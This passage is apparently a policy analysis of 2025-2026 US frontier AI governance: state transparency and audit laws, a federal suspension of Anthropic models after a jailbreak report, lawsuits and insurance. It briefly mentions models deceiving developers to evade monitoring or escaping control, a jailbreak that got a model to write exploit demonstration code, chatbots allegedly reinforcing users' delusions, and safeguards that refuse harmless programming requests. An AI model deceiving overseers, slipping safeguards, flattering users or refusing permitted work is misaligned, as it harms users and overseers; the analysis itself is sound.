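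| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

All three laws require large developers to publish information and follow a written plan, the first two steps on the five-step scale. Only Illinois requires the third step, independent evaluation, and its evaluator checks the company's compliance instead of testing its models.

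Few models are above the computing threshold today. Crowell & Moring reports that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Smaller companies whose models cross the threshold will have lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about a model's intended uses.

### What a developer must reveal

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for spotting dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects its model weights from theft. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to show them every model.

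When or before it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

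The report can come out on the same day as the model. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, and it does not have to send officials a fuller version. By contrast, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a nearly complete report.

The state laws are clearer than the EU's about models that a company uses only internally. California requires the framework to cover the dangers of internal use, including the chance that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those dangers every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Illinois and New York have similar rules. Officials could learn of a dangerous model before the public can use it, but they would see only a summary of what the company chose to assess.

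The California and Illinois laws generally require developers to report an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, is not a "critical safety incident" until it leads to a death or injury, and neither is a model's escape from control. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it injured nobody, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have to fit that description before the laws required a report.

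### Weak promises kept and strong promises broken

Suppose Company A's framework says that its staff will ask each new model 20 questions about biological weapons, and that the chief executive will then decide what to do. The next model gives dangerously good answers to 15 of them. The chief executive adds a line to the terms of use forbidding weapons research, releases the model and publishes the results. The company appears to have complied with SB 53 if its framework covers all ten required topics and it has told the truth.

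Suppose Company B promises in its frontier AI framework that outside experts will spend four weeks attacking every new model before release. A rival is about to launch, so Company B stops the tests after three weeks. It has broken the law even if its model is safe, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their legal compliance documents separate from their broader promises. Before the launch, Company B could also have cut its test to three weeks. It would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, by which time the model might already have been on sale.

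Before 2026, Company B could have dropped the fourth week without telling anyone. Under the law, it must now keep the promise, explain publicly why it has withdrawn it, or risk a lawsuit. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework.

Outsiders would struggle to find out how long a developer's tests lasted, so California and Illinois protect employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to complain inside the company. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

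The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The same developer could face a fine of up to $600 million under the EU AI Act. If launching a week early is worth more than $1 million to Company B, the fine alone gives it little reason to finish the tests, although a public lawsuit might also drive customers away.

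### What Illinois auditors will check

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and met the law's other requirements on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority to do the job.

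To keep auditors independent, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

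The law is less clear about what standard the auditor should apply. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which cover how to gather and weigh evidence but not how safe a model should be. The auditor would therefore mostly check the company against its own framework. An auditor could report that Company A had complied fully, because it asked the 20 questions it had promised to ask. An auditor would have to report Company B's missing week if it was a material departure from that company's framework.

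Industry groups raised a similar problem before the bill passed. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or clear official guidance. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said an early draft would have let his next-door neighbor be an auditor. Lawmakers then added the qualification rules, but Illinois still does not license auditors or approve them in advance.

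A bad audit carries no penalty of its own. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If the audit shows that the developer broke its framework, the attorney general can sue over the breach. The developer can be fined for failing to commission an audit, but the law does not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or take a model off the market.

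The audits are also scheduled by the calendar rather than by when models are released. A developer could launch a model in February, have its audit in December and publish the findings in January, when it might already have replaced the model.

One part of SB 315 resembles a license. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but not whether its models are safe. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

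### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

In September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 creates a system for recognizing expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide what qualifications these organizations need and when they should lose their status. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, which the agency considers along with their expertise and independence. The law explicitly does not require any developer to use one of these organizations or undergo an audit.

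An earlier, more ambitious draft would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Auditors would have used one set to check whether a system met California law and a more advanced set to identify systems that went well beyond it. The final law drops the commission and both sets of standards. Instead, the agency must look at existing standards when it decides who qualifies, and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

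The difference matters because a respected public standard could have become as hard to avoid as DO-178C, the aircraft software standard. Under the final law, two recognized organizations could test the same model in different ways, though the working groups may still agree on common methods. A court hearing a claim about harm can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as a voluntary and flexible framework and said California was acting because the federal government would not or could not.

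AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or carries out an AI audit covered by the law must be registered with a state agency from January 1, 2029. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and sign their reports, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

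Lawmakers weakened this bill too. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after signing a favorable report. Lawmakers also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2029. An earlier California State Assembly analysis recorded no formal opposition, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had warned that audits were expensive and that the auditing industry was still developing.

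Illinois will require audits a year before California's register has to open. Developers can use the same auditors in both states, so Illinois may create most of the demand for the profession that California is trying to regulate.

### How the bills changed on the way to signature

California first tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

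The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The main argument for the law, given in its findings, is that major developers already published safety frameworks, but some reported too little or inconsistently, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged that transparency would not be enough, because safety would also depend on developers "taking due care", but SB 53 does not impose a general duty of care.

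New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. MultiState found that it left out the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

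Hochul's objection to vague duties was fair, since a company needs to know what the law expects of it. Lawmakers could have answered it by writing more detailed requirements, but they mostly adopted a law that lets each company write its own.

Illinois, by contrast, added audits to the California model. The state senate passed the bill 52 to 5 in May 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wanted similar laws in several states to serve as a national standard. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI argued that the danger was already visible, because three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

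Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, opposed the audits, saying that companies with few or no lawyers could not afford them. He also complained that Illinois was departing from a framework that three states were supposed to share. His argument about cost is weak for now, because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit. Kudon replied that $500 million would become a modest sum as the industry grew.

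The largest developers supported the law, perhaps because they accepted real scrutiny, because they saw that it would require little change from them, or both. A company that already publishes a framework and pays outside testers would have only a few new things to do, fewer than a rival that does neither.

Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Capitol News Illinois that he welcomed the Illinois bill as a modest start, but worried that such low requirements could become the long-term norm instead of leading to stronger ones. The states have some ways to strengthen their laws, unless Congress overrides them. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change which models and companies SB 53 covers. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must propose any changes it thinks necessary. New York's new office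 may be able to move faster because it can write its own rules.

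## Has the White House become a gatekeeper in practice?

The state laws let developers decide whether to release a frontier model. In June 2026 the federal government took over that decision twice, with no AI statute authorizing it to do so. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another. Both companies went ahead once officials agreed. In an order signed ten days before the first intervention, President Trump had expressly denied creating a licensing system.

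### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit flaws, some decades old, in widely used software. Such a model could help defenders repair software or help criminals break in. On May 6 the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the administration was studying an executive order on future models of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He wanted companies to release them only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reported.

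The White House soon backed away from the comparison. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (quoted in Castro, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). On May 21, Trump then postponed the order's signing ceremony hours before it was due to start. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each spoken to the president shortly before. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead in AI. The leaked draft would have let the government see models 90 days before launch, but only if companies agreed.

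On June 2, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Officials had until August 1 to work out the details.

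Nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That day, Sacks cited the ban on new licensing to reassure people who feared an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the ban covers only the review scheme that the order sets up. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

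### Eighteen or nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

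Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to teiss' article of the same title. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the concern in any detail.

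The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger,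 but the government did not publish an evaluation that outsiders could check against the company's.

On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Some accounts give 18 days, which is how long the controls lasted, and others give 19, which is about how long the public was without Fable.

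### OpenAI gets a green light

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once. On June 26 it instead gave access to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that officials had requested a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

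The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI described the request as part of its continuing work with the government, and no one has shown what it would have done without the Fable suspension.

Neither intervention used the review framework that Trump had ordered, because officials had not finished writing it. Officials said it was ready in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

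The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

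### Comparing the practice with the FDA

| | FDA approval | White House practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Acts of Congress | A voluntary order, plus a disputed use of export controls |
| Published standard | Regulations and guidance on adequate trials | None; the hacking benchmark is classified and the framework secret |
| Evidence demanded | Laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing data | Access to the model, with no public list of required tests |
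| Deadline | A goal of six or ten months for most new kinds of drug | Up to 30 days under the order, but nothing on what happens when time runs out |
| Appeal | The company can answer objections or go to court | No published procedure |

The legal authority is weak because the government treated the use of a model as an export. Export control law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter, without warning, that it needs a license to send something abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. But someone in Paris who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, while the model stays on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud suppliers.

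Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is hard to call this a "release" of technology, since the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but covered foreigners from all countries. The government could reply that access to a model lets foreign rivals copy some of its abilities by training their own model on its answers.

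Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible, especially for the model's weights or for answers that would help someone build a cyberweapon. He is less sure that it covers all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. A lawsuit filed on June 23, a week before the controls ended, challenged the government's reading.

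The difference from the FDA is just as large on evidence. A drug company knows in advance what kind of trials it must run. Anthropic says its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. This did not prevent a suspension three days after release. The order's test also covers only hacking ability, so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify for review.

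The 30-day limit gives developers less certainty than it seems to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin or what would justify an extension. She proposes that a developer should be free to release its model when the limit expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. The FDA's rules for new drugs worked much the same way until 1962.

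Developers have no clear way to contest a decision. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations. In an August 3 letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked the administration how a company could present technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal. They also asked what legal authority officials had to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls.

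### What could a developer learn about safety methods?

The Fable suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic might not have done so without pressure, because it regarded the behavior as routine defensive work.

But a rival would learn little from this about how to avoid a suspension. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard to tell what was missing. Nor has anyone explained whether 99 percent was required or 90 would have been enough. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it does not show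 how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

The new safeguard also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Excessive caution can hurt defenders too. The senators wrote that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack, because American models refused too many of its requests. A regulator that rewarded developers only for blocking more requests could make this problem worse.

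Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. Under its proposal, a jailbreak would be more serious if it:

- gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not.
- works for many kinds of attack.
- takes little effort to turn into a real attack.
- is easy for other people to find.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. If the government adopted a scale like this, developers could more easily predict which flaws might lead to a suspension. They would still have to work out which safeguards prevent those flaws. Officials would also need to check the scores independently, since companies have an incentive to rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor.

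CAISI could help by publishing what it learns from testing different companies' models. But the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing reports on its assessments, according to De Mooy. Without published reviews like the FDA's, a developer may learn from CAISI that its safeguard works unusually well, while everyone else has to guess how well it works.

### Is this licensing under another name?

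The Center for American Progress calls the practice "de facto licensing." It argues that no single step amounts to a license, but that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. The center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but fears that a president could use secret powers to favor a political ally or punish a critic. It wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts.

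Those fears have some basis in Anthropic's case. The Defense Department had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" and was already fighting it in court over the label. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the suspension, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. This doesn't prove the suspension was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

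At the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, even though he opposes drug-style approval for AI, which he expects would become slow and political. He argues that the FDA at least has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds, whereas with frontier models "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release."

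"Licensing" describes OpenAI's experience better than Anthropic's. OpenAI waited for official agreement before its broad launch, as a license applicant would. Anthropic released Fable without such agreement, and the government blocked it from the market three days later. Once the controls were in place, however, the burden shifted to Anthropic, which had to satisfy officials before it could sell the model again.

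A voluntary review can also become hard to refuse even when no one makes an explicit threat. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) points out that a developer must approach the government to find out whether the classified benchmark covers its model. The government also helps choose which organizations get early access, so taking part may bring a commercial advantage. Still, a company could stay away if it thought officials were unlikely to escalate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that such refusals could leave gaps in the review.

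Some secrecy may be justified, because publishing exactly how the NSA tests a model's hacking ability might reveal American methods and weaknesses to foreign intelligence agencies. Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. He adds that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the secret framework probably doesn't explain how.

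That supports keeping the test questions secret, but not the whole process. As De Mooy notes, the government has long published the technical limits in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption that needs a license, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could publish which abilities trigger a review, how long it may last and how a company can object. Albergotti's argument also makes the review sound less like a safety gatekeeper. If the review is mainly meant to prepare the government, a model could complete it without anyone deciding that the model was safe for the public.

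### A lighter approach since September

The White House moved further from formal approval in the fall. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts June's review scheme with September's voluntary accord, which relies on companies to regulate themselves. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior defense official, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

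By mid-October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the group was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that companies were responsible if their products hacked into websites. The group was considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Such reports would give officials more information, but only after something had gone wrong.

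Clayton has compared his approach to aviation, where he said the government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison leaves out the certificates an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. He has rejected a pause in AI development and said the government should stay informed without "holding people back".

The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. As Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains, the task force coordinates investigations and lawsuits, and its stated duties do not include reviewing models before release. When Clayton's group met the companies on December 3, the milestones they announced concerned internal controls, auditors and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

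Clayton's group has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in February 2027. He has already indicated that he sees less need for new rules than many of the administration's critics do. He argues in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

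## Can liability, insurance or purchasing rules do the work of a gatekeeper?

The history of other industries gives some support to Clayton's view that existing laws can deal with harm from AI. Judges, insurers and large customers have all led companies to adopt safety methods that no regulator had ordered, by making it expensive not to.

### How a known precaution becomes a legal duty

Negligence means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done (the standard of care), and that this caused the injury. No statute has to list the precautions, because a judge or jury decides after the injury what was reasonable.

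Following common industry practice does not always protect a company from liability. In March 1928, two American tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbor. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In 1932 the appeals judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a radio was cheap and clearly useful. He reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device.

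Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a system for monitoring AI agents costs $2 million a year. Without it, the developer has a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in that does $500 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. If monitoring would prevent 80 percent of such break-ins, it would reduce the expected harm by $4 million a year, twice its cost, and a developer that skipped it would look negligent. But if the chance of a break-in were only 0.1 percent, monitoring would reduce the expected harm by only $400,000 a year, and skipping it would be reasonable.

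Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers still have to argue about the same quantities. For frontier models, nobody has a reliable figure for the 1 percent, and few safeguards have one for the 80 percent. Liability therefore works best for safety methods that researchers have already validated. It can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since a worrying test result may end up in front of a jury, although running no tests could itself be negligent.

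### What people suing AI companies say went wrong

One lawsuit concerns a safety check that OpenAI already had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend was stalking her. She says OpenAI's automated safety system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut off his account. According to the complaint, an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The woman reported him to OpenAI in November, and police arrested him in January 2026.

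If she is right, the precaution would have been easy, since OpenAI only had to leave the account closed. But automated systems also flag harmless people, so it was sensible to have an employee check the result. The dispute is about whether this employee's check was careless.

Many other claims concern the chatbot's design. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs say that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing, and that it designed the chatbot to agree with users, reinforcing delusions and suicidal thoughts. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported that lawyers filed three more suits in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy.

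These plaintiffs also rely on product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective design even if nobody proves carelessness. It traditionally covers products but not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". In 2025, the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot, treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. She was also not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided which safeguards the chatbot should have had.

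Another federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that he decided only whether the suit could run alongside a related case in state court. Neither ruling set a standard of care for AI developers.

### Proving the cause and paying for the harm

Even a careless developer escapes liability if its carelessness did not cause the injury. Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI because the gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it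 was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

Causation is hard to prove even with good statistics. An American claimant usually has to show that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. That may be possible if a filter stops 80 percent of dangerous requests, but the claimant will probably lose if it stops only 40 percent, even though the filter might be well worth its cost across millions of users. A terrorist might also have used several companies' models and a textbook, making it unclear whose safeguard would have prevented the attack.

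In California, a defendant that developed an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). This could help the victim of a break-in by AI agents, although the victim would still have to prove the rest of the case.

A company could not pay for the largest disasters, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent them. Imagine a developer worth $50 billion with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the public would gain more than twice that amount. Athrappully reports that Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November that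 a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

Smaller cases can still add up to large sums. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child-safety claims, which Florida and New Mexico rejected. That is far more than the $1 million fines in the state AI laws. Congress is also considering liability rules in the SAFE AI Act.

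### Asking a judge to act before the harm

Damages come after an injury, but a court can sometimes order a company to stop a dangerous activity. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked for a temporary order to stop it developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The order would let existing models stay in use, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026).

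La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that Bloomberg Law described Florida's request as a form of prior authorization. If the judge granted it, OpenAI would face something like premarket approval, but its rivals would not. The judge would also have to decide who could approve the guardrails and what tests they had to pass, questions the FDA took decades to work out for drugs. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

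Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they want to stop the company from building self-improving models without first demonstrating that such models act in line with human values. No test can yet show this reliably, so such an order might in effect ban these models.

On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued five leading developers under California's unfair competition law. They want a court to forbid any system more capable than each company's current best. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and have forced the groups to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely partly on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, so the suit may make executives more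 guarded in public.

### How boiler insurers made inspection compulsory

An insurer can act before an accident by refusing to cover a customer who lacks a safeguard. Steam boilers powered much of nineteenth-century industry, and they often exploded. In 1866 businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. If they found a dangerous crack, the owner had to repair it or lose the insurance.

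The company could price this work because it saw many boilers and many failures. In the 1880s the United States had more than 100 boiler explosions a year, and the company published lists of them. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 uninspected boilers explode each year, and that each explosion costs $10,000. An insurer would expect to pay $20 per boiler. If inspection cut the explosions to five, it would expect to pay $5, so an inspection costing $10 would pay for itself. Engineers later used what inspectors had learned to write common standards for building boilers, and many states made such standards law.

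Electrical safety developed in a similar way. Fire insurers funded the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested wiring and appliances, and manufacturers wanted its mark because insurers and local inspectors looked for it.

Insurers have much less evidence for judging the risks of frontier AI than for boilers. Developers release a few models a year and replace them within months, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Boilers also tend to explode one at a time, whereas a flaw in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of insured customers on the same day.

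### What insurers are doing about AI

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to pay for certain injuries or losses caused by AI-generated text or images. An exclusion makes a business bear more of its own risk, but unlike a boiler inspection, it doesn't give the business a safeguard to adopt in exchange for cover.

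Other companies sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German insurer, has for several years assessed AI systems and then covered losses when they perform worse than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, comes closer to the boiler model. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a standard for the AI agents businesses use, and it links insurance to audits and tests against it. The tests check for problems such as leaked data and harmful output.

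A business that wants this insurance has a reason to adopt the safeguards in the standard. But AIUC-1 mainly concerns agents sold to businesses, so it does not determine whether a developer may train or release a new frontier model. The standard is also too new for anyone to have loss records like those boiler insurers used to check whether their inspections worked.

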